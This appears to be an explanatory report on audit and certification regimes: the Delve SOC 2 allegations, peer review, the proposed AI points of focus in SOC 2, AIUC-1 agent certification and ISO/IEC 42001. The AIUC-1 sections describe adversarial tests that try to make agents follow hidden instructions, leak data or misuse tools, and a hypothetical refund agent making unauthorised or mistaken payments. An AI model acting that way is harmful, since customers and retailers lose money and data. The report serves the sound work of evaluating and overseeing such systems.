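Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes how their tools can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, so the client no longer has to submit dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some refer their clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones.

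That article appeared on 1 February 2026, more than a month before the public accusations against Delve. Accountants quoted in it complained that some vendors promised "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source would be identical except for the client's logo. Other accountants worried that a few firms with small staffs were signing large numbers of reports, and that examiners in a hurry would take a client's word for things they should have tested.

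These accountants compete with the cheaper firms they criticise, so they have an interest in persuading clients that good work costs more. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Both could be right, because an accountant can still examine evidence properly when software gathers it faster.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold automated compliance work and promised to make companies compliant within days. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025 in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an email warning that a Google spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports was public. The email also claimed the reports were fraudulent.

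In March 2026, an anonymous former customer who had exchanged information with people at other customer companies published detailed accusations against Delve (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The former customer alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence of things that never happened, including minutes of board meetings, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. The former customer also alleges that audit firms approved the resulting reports without independent checks.

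Much of this account is first-hand. The writer says Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and added certification to a second security standard and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid for only $30 an hour. The writer says Delve later treated an automated scan as sufficient and the penetration test never took place. The writer also says Delve marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

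The writer admits that the company adopted standard policies from Delve that it knew were inaccurate, and said nothing when a questionnaire tool used them to give a business customer false answers. This gives the writer a motive to blame Delve, but the admission is also embarrassing, which makes the account somewhat more believable.

In the leaked files, deepdelver counted 575 text files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for the other security standard. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The writer also found that all 259 Type 2 SOC 2 reports described the same tests with the same results.

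Some of the reports lacked a company description, a network diagram and a signature because the customer had not yet supplied them. According to deepdelver, these reports already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion.

### What the leaked files can show

Shared sentences in system descriptions are weak evidence of fraud. Many small software companies rent the same cloud services and use the same security products, so a template can describe their systems accurately. Finding the same sentence in two reports also doesn't establish that the rest of the text matches.

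The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that none lost any would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. All 259 also stated that no key employee's role had changed significantly. A third result read "because there no security incidents", with the same word missing every time.

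One control was that the company has insurance against cyberattacks. The stated result was that the auditor could not test this control because no attack had occurred, but an auditor can check for insurance at any time by asking to see the policy.

Together, these results are strong evidence that someone copied text that should have recorded an accountant's separate work for each client. They do not establish who wrote the text or what happened afterwards. Both sides describe files in the spreadsheet as drafts. A vendor might fill a draft with expected results for an auditor to check and correct, although this would be risky because a busy auditor could easily leave the text unchanged. If the files predate the auditors' work, their uniformity does not prove that the auditors tested nothing.

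The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would provide better evidence. If the drafts and signed versions differed in the expected places, and the papers contained each client's own records, the worst accusation would be wrong for those clients. Missing papers, or papers that were identical across clients, would make the auditors hard to defend. The leaked reports are also weak evidence of how secure the customers were, since a company with a worthless report may still protect its data well.

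### Delve's reply

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It describes what critics call pre-filled evidence as standard templates. According to the newsletter Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it also attributes the similarities between reports to industry-standard templates.

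Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had already replied to the December email in a message that deepdelver reproduces. Kaushik told customers that the claims were false, that they were compliant and that the incident did not affect the validity of their reports. Kaushik acknowledged that human error had made public a document with customer information and links to draft reports, but wrote that no outsider had gained access to Delve's platform or its sensitive databases. That acknowledgement is evidence that the spreadsheet is authentic, but not that every copied file now in circulation is.

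Delve later blamed the leak on a "coordinated targeted cyberattack", according to AllMind's news summary *Backer Y Combinator drops Delve on compliance allegations*. Delve also announced a new network of auditors, free repeat audits and penetration tests, and more openness about its audits. Offering free audits does not mean Delve admits the first ones were bad. But if Delve pays for the new audits and picks the firms, customers would have reason to question the auditors' independence.

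As Delve says, only an accountant can give a SOC 2 opinion, but that does not show who wrote the opinions in the drafts. An auditor who signs conclusions that a vendor wrote is responsible for the signature, but the vendor still has to explain why it wrote them.

### What investors, customers and the AICPA did next

Y Combinator removed Delve from its public list of companies. Delve co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a university digest of TechCrunch reporting. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve, then restored the main one. The software companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to Delve's competitors, according to Inc.

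The public record on Delve consists mainly of accusations, a denial and the departures of investors and customers. None of these is a finding that Delve or an auditor broke a rule. Investors and customers may leave to protect their reputations before anyone has established the facts. Many state licensing boards keep complaints confidential until they bring charges, so a board's silence would not mean it had cleared anyone.

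In an April interview with the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's Pawlicki spoke of vendors "allegedly" promising favourable opinions and drafting standard reports for accountants who had done no work. She did not name Delve. She said that most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the software properly, but that a copied report signed by someone with no involvement was worthless, even to the company that had paid for it.

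That company can lose more than its fee. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may face the legal and regulatory consequences themselves. The retailer in the refund example could find that it had promised its customers protections that its supplier never had in place.

### How copied reports could pass

State boards of accountancy license the people and firms that sign SOC 2 reports, and they can suspend or revoke those licences. The boards rely heavily on complaints, so someone usually has to notice a bad report before they act. They have less power over a software vendor, because it doesn't hold an accounting licence.

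Peer review is supposed to find poor work without waiting for a complaint. According to the AICPA's *See common peer review deficiencies from SOC 1® and SOC 2® engagements* (2019), AICPA members in public practice generally have to work in firms enrolled in a monitoring programme. According to the anonymous website SOC 2 Auditors, firms that examine SOC 2 controls need a System Review, in which another accounting firm evaluates their quality controls and inspects some of their work. State accounting societies administer most of these reviews, and a national committee handles the larger firms.

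Reviews normally take place every three years and cover one year's work, so reports from the other two years usually go unreviewed. A new firm can sign reports for about 18 months before its first review is due. Delve had existed for less than three years when the spreadsheet leaked, so an established audit firm could have signed all its reports for Delve's clients between two reviews.

The audit firm also chooses and pays its reviewer, just as its clients choose and pay the firm. The AICPA (2026) publishes a guide for firms on where to find reviewers and what to ask before selecting one. The profession limits the risk in this arrangement by having an administering body accept or reject each completed review and having specialists re-examine some reviewers' work.

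Even a strict reviewer could miss copying by reading only one SOC 2 file, because that file might contain a plausible description, a full set of tests and no obvious contradictions. The reviewer can see the copying only by comparing the file with another client's report. The AICPA acknowledged in a May 2026 alert to reviewers that one file is often not enough to address this risk, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short examinations, may now select several files, often about five, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

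A reviewer who compares five of a firm's reports is likely to find copying if it is common. Suppose half of the firm's reports come from one template and the reviewer picks five at random. The chance that at least two come from the template is 1 − 0.5⁵ − 5 × 0.5⁵, or about 81%. If only a tenth of the reports come from the template, the chance is about 8%. A reviewer can improve those odds by choosing reports for clients who came through the same vendor.

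If the reports don't reflect each client's own risks, the reviewer will probably classify the work as "nonconforming", meaning it materially fails to meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to inspect its completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the people leading upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms and advise them on which files to select.

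The AICPA published a list of common faults in SOC examinations in 2019. *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles*, by the accounting firm Maner Costerisan, mentions a December 2022 AICPA alert to reviewers that discussed the particular risks of these examinations.

Customers would have struggled to spot the copying themselves because SOC 2 reports are confidential. A retailer might see its own supplier's report and no other from the same auditor. The leak made it possible to compare hundreds of them. Some customers don't even read the report they have. deepdelver found that quite a few large companies simply ticked a box, while others asked for proof that deepdelver's own company could not supply. Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, likewise argues that buyers relax once a supplier hands over its report.

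A retailer can at least check the firm that signed the SOC 2 report by looking up the firm's state licence and asking for its latest peer review report and the letter accepting it. Many peer review results are public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) collected 24,041 AICPA peer review records and matched 261 firms that perform SOC 2 work. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which also sells compliance software. A pass is reassuring, but it may predate the SOC 2 report by two years, and the reviewer may have looked mainly at other kinds of work.

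### Keeping vendors out of the auditor's decisions

Peer reviewers look at firms' completed work, and the AICPA has also tried to address the business arrangements that may lead accountants to do that work badly. Suppose a firm issues 300 reports a year and one vendor refers 250 of the clients. The firm risks one fee if it gives an unfavourable opinion to a client who came directly, but if the vendor referred the client and promised a clean report, the firm may also lose the other 249 referrals.

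The AICPA's ethics guidance, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), identifies this dependence on referrals as a threat to independence. It also warns accountants about vendors that set the audit fee as part of a package, impose a deadline, sit in on the accountant's discussions with the client or charge the accountant for access to evidence. An accountant who can't reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level should decline or end the engagement. The guidance says advertising a guaranteed "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules, even if the vendor writes the advertisement.

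In August 2026, the AICPA was also considering how private equity and technology affect its independence rules (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). Separately, it has been exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating firms a badge of quality.

### The proposed revisions to SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA proposed a revision of the Trust Services Criteria themselves. The draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements in areas that need more attention, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. It would also add points of focus, which are notes on what to consider when applying a criterion, about several AI subjects:

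- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- manipulation of a model through its prompts
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- the management of training data
- disclosure that AI generated an output
- risks from automated decisions

For the refund agent, an accountant might examine whether the supplier tests the agent against customers who try to trick it, and whether anyone reviews the alerts from its monitoring software. This would be an improvement on a report that covers only passwords and backups. But *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, explains that a supplier's controls don't have to address every point of focus under the existing criteria. The supplier and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. If the AICPA keeps that approach, two suppliers could both receive favourable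 opinions after doing very different amounts of work on AI.

The AICPA is taking comments on the revision until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt them earlier. A retailer that buys an agent in 2027 may therefore still receive a report based on the 2017 criteria. In November, the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria that suppliers use to describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA and the company behind AIUC-1 are also piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

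## AIUC-1: certification, repeated testing and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. To earn the certificate, a supplier lets an outside auditor check its controls and lets testers try to make the agent misbehave. The testers then return at least every three months. An accountant, by contrast, can give a supplier a favourable SOC 2 opinion without testing how its agent responds to requests, such as a customer asking for a refund.

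The standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and planned to supply insurance, audits and certification for agents. The accounting firm KPMG holds a certificate. According to KPMG's announcement, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. The finance-software company BlackLine announced its certificate on 18 November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

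### The six control areas

AIUC set out the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The filing reproduces the standard's 15 July 2026 release, which has 51 active requirements in six areas.

| Area | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from other customers |
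| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC illustrates the standard with a refund agent that tries to make an unauthorised payment. Requirement D003 addresses this risk by making the supplier restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate or size of its transactions and record its tool calls. Under D004, outside experts test the tool calls at least every three months by trying to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its role.

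Under requirement E004, the supplier must list the system changes that need formal approval, such as a new model, a significant edit to the agent's instructions or the removal of a guardrail, and name someone to approve each kind. Under C002, the supplier must test such changes itself before release. Neither requirement makes the supplier wait for an outside test, so a new model could serve customers for weeks before AIUC examines it.

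It is less clear which requirement covers an overpayment that stays within the agent's limits. If the agent refunds £40 to a customer who was owed nothing, it has used an approved tool and stayed under its cap. Requirement C012 provides for outside tests of extra risks, but the supplier lists those risks itself. If it leaves out mistaken refunds, it may never have anyone test for them.

AIUC's filing also describes two of the standard's oversight requirements as optional, one to flag high-risk outputs for human review and another to let users intervene while the agent is working. Suppliers can also choose whether to include continuing checks on the agent's outputs, according to the filing. Human approval of sensitive payments and logs that reveal tampering are supplementary controls. A certified refund agent could therefore lack the live monitoring that a retailer would most want, although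 the supplier must have a plan for responding to serious failures.

### From application to certificate

The supplier of the refund agent first chooses what to certify. The audit firm Schellman says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those with the most freedom to act or the most sensitive data. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". A supplier could instead certify the agent that answers delivery questions, leave out the one that pays refunds, and still advertise that it holds AIUC-1.

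Once the supplier has set the scope, AIUC gathers the supplier's policies, technical documents and test procedures and looks for gaps. It then works with the supplier to close them, for example by rewriting a policy or adding a safeguard. AIUC runs its adversarial tests only after these fixes, trying to make the agent invent facts, leak data, follow hidden instructions or misuse its tools.

The accredited auditor then examines the evidence and reports on whether the controls meet the standard. AIUC reviews this report and the test results and issues the certificate. Schellman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

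That is quick compared with the period a Type 2 SOC 2 report usually covers, which limits what the first audit can show. For example, AIUC-1 calls for quarterly reviews of who has access to the AI system. If a supplier began these reviews to qualify for the certificate, its first auditor might see only one and could not tell whether the supplier would continue them.

The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent. AIUC repeats its technical tests during that time, and the supplier goes through another full assessment to renew.

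### What it takes to pass

Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and holds a certificate, says the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. The notes to a podcast episode titled *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and Schellman, describe the result as pass or fail across thousands of these attempts.

An agent can probably pass without resisting every attack. If the refund agent resists each attack 99.9% of the time and AIUC makes 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that it resists them all is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if good agents regularly earn the certificate, either the pass mark allows some failures or many of the scenarios are easy. A buyer needs to know the pass mark and what the agent did when it failed, since revealing another customer's address is much worse than giving a rude answer.

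Even an agent with no failures in 3,000 random trials could plausibly have a true failure rate of up to 0.1%, which would mean 100 failures a day at 100,000 daily conversations. Test results are only a loose guide to live use, because testers choose difficult scenarios and most customers are not attacking the agent, but customers also make mistakes and requests that no tester thought of.

### What a test every three months adds

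Repeated testing shortens the time a new fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a model update causes the refund agent to overpay 50 customers a day by £40 each. If the update comes at a random time, the next test is on average about 46 days away with quarterly testing and 183 days away with annual testing. The retailer would lose about £91,000 before the quarterly test and £365,000 before the annual one.

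Those estimates assume that the test finds the fault. If each quarterly test had a 50% chance of finding it, the average delay would rise to about 137 days and the loss to about £274,000. A test aimed at prompt attacks and data leaks might have almost no chance of detecting that the agent had misread a returns policy.

Zhang and Esposito put the useful life of a test result at about five weeks. If that held for the refund agent, one test a year would provide useful information for about a tenth of the year, and four evenly spaced tests for about 38% of it. This rough estimate suggests that quarterly tests are a large improvement on annual ones but still leave long periods uncovered.

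In three months, the agent might handle nine million conversations, while the testers see its replies to a few thousand test prompts. Those replies cannot show how many real customers received the wrong refund. A monitoring platform records the real conversations but can only show attacks that customers have already tried. The retailer benefits from both, because a tester can find a weakness before a thief does and the platform can find ordinary errors that the tests did not cover.

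In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC says that scheduled testing alone is inadequate and recommends that banks also reassess a system after any material change, such as a new model version, a new tool, higher transaction limits or a different customer population. The refund agent's supplier could likewise ask for a targeted retest whenever it raises the refund cap or connects a loyalty-points tool.

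### The auditors

Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor on 3 February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). AIUC-1 makes the copying alleged in SOC 2 reports harder, because AIUC runs the agent and gets results specific to it. The documents the auditor examines could still come from a template.

Other firms soon joined as auditors. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation on 13 May. When the accounting firm Sensiba announced its own provisional accreditation, it listed BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors. Sensiba (2026) reported full accreditation on 4 November. The British standards and certification company BSI offers the audit of operational controls, which covers a company's governance, policies and processes.

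Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor that gives no consulting or advice and has no conflicts of interest. It does avoid the conflict that arises when a firm judges controls it designed. But the supplier being audited still pays the auditor, as Zeltser notes, and each newly approved firm gives suppliers another auditor to switch to.

Suppliers cannot choose a more lenient tester, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. This is an advantage over SOC 2, where one accounting firm performs all the tests and the client can replace it. The drawback is that a weakness in AIUC's methods could affect every certified agent at once. AIUC acknowledges this risk in general terms in its filing, warning that reliance on a few assurance firms or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

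### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint product, which the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

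A retailer would benefit from seeing both reports on the refund agent. The SOC 2 examination can establish who is able to change the agent's settings, and the AIUC-1 tests can establish how the agent responds to a customer who falsely claims to be a manager. The supplier might also save money if one accountant can use the same access records for both.

The word "comprehensive" would be an overstatement if the AIUC-1 part keeps its optional requirements, because two suppliers could hold the same certificate with different amounts of human review. The AICPA also represents accountants who would earn fees from these examinations, so its support for the product is not independent evidence that the tests work.

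Peer review of an accountant's SOC 2 files may not cover AIUC's adversarial tests. Before giving the combined product more weight than two separate reports, a buyer should find out whether anyone outside AIUC checks the test scenarios, the scoring and the decision to certify.

### One company in several roles

AIUC takes part in nearly every stage of the process:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
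| Write the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approve the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the auditor | Supplier |
| Help the supplier close gaps | AIUC |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Audit the controls | Accredited auditor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell insurance for the agent | AIUC |

Zeltser considers this the most serious structural problem with AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC gains customers if the standard is popular, which gives it a reason to keep the requirements manageable. It helps suppliers prepare for tests it then runs, so a failure would reflect partly on its own advice. Each certificate it issues may also bring in an insurance customer.

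AIUC approves auditors itself, without a separate body such as UKAS, and the auditors need its approval to keep selling AIUC-1 audits. An auditor who thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to criticise the company that controls its access to this market. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority.

He compares the arrangement with credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and an agency that gives low ratings risks losing business to a more generous rival. This model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

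A bond issuer could ask several agencies for a rating and use the best, but only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, which removes some of the pressure on it to be lenient. AIUC still has to persuade suppliers to seek AIUC-1, and they could instead choose ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, or decide that a SOC 2 report is enough.

### Whether insurance keeps AIUC honest

AIUC's founders answer the objection by arguing that if AIUC certified a dangerous agent and then insured it, AIUC would bear the losses directly. The podcast notes likewise say that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". A recruitment profile by Why You Should Join says AIUC prices its insurance on the audit, so a sloppy audit would also lead it to charge too little.

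LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies similar reasoning to the regulation of the largest AI developers. It objects to developers choosing their own safety auditors and would require them to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on the risk assessment. AIUC-1 includes insurance but also lets clients choose their auditor, which is the practice LawAI objects to.

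How strong this incentive is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Let F be what AIUC earns by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, L the insured losses it expects the agent to cause, and s the share of those losses that AIUC pays. Certifying the agent is profitable for AIUC, leaving aside its reputation, when:

F > s × L

Suppose F is $100,000 and L is $500,000. If AIUC paid every claim itself, it would expect to lose $400,000 and should refuse to issue the certificate. If other insurers paid 95% of each claim, AIUC's share would be only $25,000 and it would expect to gain $75,000. AIUC needs to bear at least 20% of the losses for the insurance to deter it from issuing the certificate.

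Other insurers carry some of the risk. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers". TBPN Digest also says traditional insurers back the policy, and the podcast notes mention Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share large risks. AIUC had raised $15 million, so it could not have paid a $50 million claim by itself, and those insurers would have to cover most of it.

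The backing insurers therefore have more reason than AIUC to worry about weak tests. They could discipline AIUC effectively by examining its methods, comparing its test results with later claims and threatening to withdraw. However, if they rely on the certificate because they lack experience with AI agents, they provide money but little scrutiny. AIUC would be more convincing if it published its share of the losses and described its insurers' checks.

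Even an insurer that bears every loss can misjudge a new kind of risk. Before 2008, the bond insurer Ambac guaranteed mortgage securities with its own capital, and the losses bankrupted its parent company in 2010. A tester with money at stake has a reason to be careful, but it may still not know which tests predict harm.

### What a policy might pay for

In early 2026, AIUC issued ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, what TBPN Digest calls the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC would not have to pay under this policy for other harm, such as the damage an agent might do to a retailer's reputation by insulting customers.

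Coverager describes policies for AI companies, which use them to protect their business customers. A retailer that uses an insured supplier's refund agent might not have a policy of its own. To recover its losses, it might first have to show that the supplier was liable under their contract.

Suppose the refund agent overpaid customers by £300,000 because the retailer had uploaded an old returns policy. The supplier might argue that its agent followed instructions correctly, and the insurer might agree. If the agent had invented a more generous returns policy, the case would look more like a hallucination. Whether the insurance pays, and how much, depends on terms that the advertised $50 million maximum doesn't show: the definitions and exclusions, the amount the insured pays first, and the limits per claim and per year.

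A company can also hold a certificate without being insured, unless AIUC requires both. If an uninsured company's agent fails, AIUC pays no claim and loses only some of its reputation. The founders' argument therefore applies in full only to agents that AIUC insures, and only for losses the policy covers, up to its limits.

Some companies may already have partial cover. In 2026, AIUC published a study of insurance for agents with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the study found "silent" cover, meaning AI risks that a policy neither includes nor excludes, in several common types of business insurance, including cyber policies. AIUC benefits if companies decide they need clearer cover, but the uncertainty is a real problem because an insurer may dispute a claim. Some insurers,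 including CFC, are adding explicit wording on AI to existing policies. An insurer that covers agents without writing the standard or issuing the certificate would have fewer of the conflicts that Zeltser describes.

### What the record can show so far

A long claims record could settle much of this argument by showing whether agents with better test results caused smaller losses, and whether AIUC had charged enough to cover them. But if the ElevenLabs policy was the first of its kind, any record for such policies was less than a year old in December 2026. The podcast notes refer to synthetic loss data, simulated losses that an insurer can use when it has too few real ones.

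A short record without claims would not prove much. Suppose AIUC insured 100 agents for ten months, and each had a 2% chance per year of causing a large claim. The chance of seeing no large claims in that time would be about 19%. Liability claims can also arrive long after the event, once the customer has discovered the loss and lawyers have argued over who caused it.

Certified companies' accounts are mostly favourable. Schellman, which audited the software company UiPath, says the process showed UiPath how its agents performed under pressure and where more safeguards could help. That suggests the tests found something useful, but Schellman doesn't specify what. Fieldguide's chief technology officer praises the standard in an announcement of the company's success. Neither account is independent evidence that certification reduces harm.

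Figures from AIUC would help more. Its July filing explains the requirements but does not report how many agents failed a first test or a retest, how many certificates AIUC had suspended or withdrawn, or how often certified agents caused incidents. A high failure rate might show that the tests are demanding, but a low one could mean either that they were easy or that AIUC had fixed the problems beforehand, so AIUC would need to report the results before and after repairs.

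The best comparison would be between similar certified and uncertified agents. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need to follow about 430 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to adjust for careful companies probably being more willing to apply, or certification could appear to prevent incidents that those companies would have avoided anyway.

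### How to read a certificate

A retailer considering a certified refund agent should ask for the full report, because the certificate alone may not describe what AIUC tested. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows, and to be wary of a vague scope such as "the agent". He also recommends checking the safety and society areas closely, because a supplier can satisfy some requirements there with documents alone. For example, the main evidence for the requirement on catastrophic misuse is the model developer's own test results.

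For the refund agent, the retailer would want to find:

- **Agent:** the product that pays refunds, rather than a chatbot from the same supplier that only answers questions.
- **Model version:** the version now serving customers, or a list of changes since the tests.
- **Tools:** the order search and payment connection that the retailer uses, with the refund limit that applied during testing.
- **Data flows:** where customers' names, addresses and payment details go, including to the developer of the underlying model.
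- **Exclusions:** any languages, channels or optional requirements that the assessment left out, and whether mistaken refunds were on the supplier's list of risks.
- **Latest retest:** its date, the release of AIUC-1 it used, the number and type of failures, and any repairs still outstanding.

The retailer should request the retest results separately because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A certificate dated February might still be valid in December even if the agent did badly in a November retest. The retailer should also ask whether AIUC suspends a certificate after a failed retest and who would tell customers. AIUC itself advises financial regulators that an assurance record should list open findings and state whether the system is approved, restricted or suspended.

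The retailer must also compare the tested agent with its own installation. AIUC tells regulators that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured the system properly. If AIUC tested the agent with a £50 refund limit and the retailer raises it to £500, the retailer needs to run new tests before letting the agent make payments.

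## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the checking of certifiers

An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation that builds or runs it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the ISO/IEC 42001 standard in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and routines that an organisation uses to govern its AI. If the refund agent's supplier holds the certificate, an outside certifier has concluded that the supplier has such a system and follows it, which does not show that the agent pays the right refunds.

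A national accreditor can check the work of an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, and other accreditors check that accreditor, whereas AIUC approves its own auditors.

### What the standard requires

The supplier makes many of the important decisions itself. It chooses the scope, which could be the whole company or a single product team. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, then decides how to treat each risk. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on subjects from data quality to incident reporting. The supplier can leave some out, but it must record its choices and justify each omission in a statement of applicability.

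Several of the requirements and controls concern systems in live use. For the refund agent, the supplier would normally have to:

- decide what to measure, how and when, and keep the results
- plan how it will monitor, repair and update the agent
- keep event logs, at least while the agent is in use
- audit its own management system at planned intervals and have senior managers review it
- correct any failure to meet the requirements, look for the cause and check that the correction worked

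The monitoring plan and the logs come from the annex, so a supplier could in theory argue that they don't apply, but it would struggle to justify that for an agent that sends money to customers.

The standard sets no maximum error rate. The supplier writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the certifier checks whether it applies them.

### The three-year audit cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers of management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage one, the certifier reads the supplier's documents and judges whether the supplier is ready for a full audit. An auditor might find, for example, that the supplier has a monitoring policy but has never carried out an internal audit.

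In stage two, the auditors look for evidence that the supplier does what its documents describe. They interview staff and sample records. For example, they might pick three updates to the refund agent and ask to see the risk assessment, test results and approval for each.

The auditors classify each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and the supplier has to correct it before the certifier can issue a certificate. If the nonconformity is minor, the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to certify.

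The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits cover only part of the management system, but they always include a review of internal audits, complaints and progress on earlier nonconformities.

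If the supplier changes the agent's model a week after one of these visits, the certifier may not look at that change for almost a year. Until then, the standard relies on the supplier's own monitoring to catch problems.

### How a certified supplier can run a bad agent

Suppose the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month, and the supplier monitors it by counting complaints. Before a model update, the agent underpays 100 customers a month and overpays another 100 by £20 each. After the update, it underpays 20 a month and overpays 600 by £20 each. Underpaid customers complain and overpaid ones generally don't, so complaints fall from about 100 a month to 20, while overpayments rise from £2,000 a month to £12,000.

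At the next surveillance audit, the supplier can show genuine records, including a written target, monthly figures and the minutes of a meeting where managers welcomed the improvement. A good auditor might still ask why the supplier measures only complaints, but is less likely to ask if the supplier's own risk assessment doesn't mention overpayment. The supplier also has little financial reason to look for overpayments, because the retailer bears the cost.

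A supplier can keep its certificate even if it knows about the fault. If it discovers the overpayments in May, records them, finds the cause and schedules a repair for September, the certifier may decide that the management system is working properly, even though the agent could keep overpaying customers until the repair.

The certificate is still some evidence that the supplier keeps logs, has named people responsible for the agent and follows up on the faults it finds. To learn about the agent itself, the retailer would have to ask the supplier what it measures and see the results.

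### Who checks the certifier

Each organisation in the chain has to meet its own written rules:

| Organisation | Checker | Rules | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Certifier | ISO/IEC 42001 | Records, interviews and samples of work |
| Certifier | National accreditor | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Office visits, audit files and audits watched in person |
| National accreditor | Other accreditors | ISO/IEC 17011 | Office visits, assessment files and assessments watched in person |

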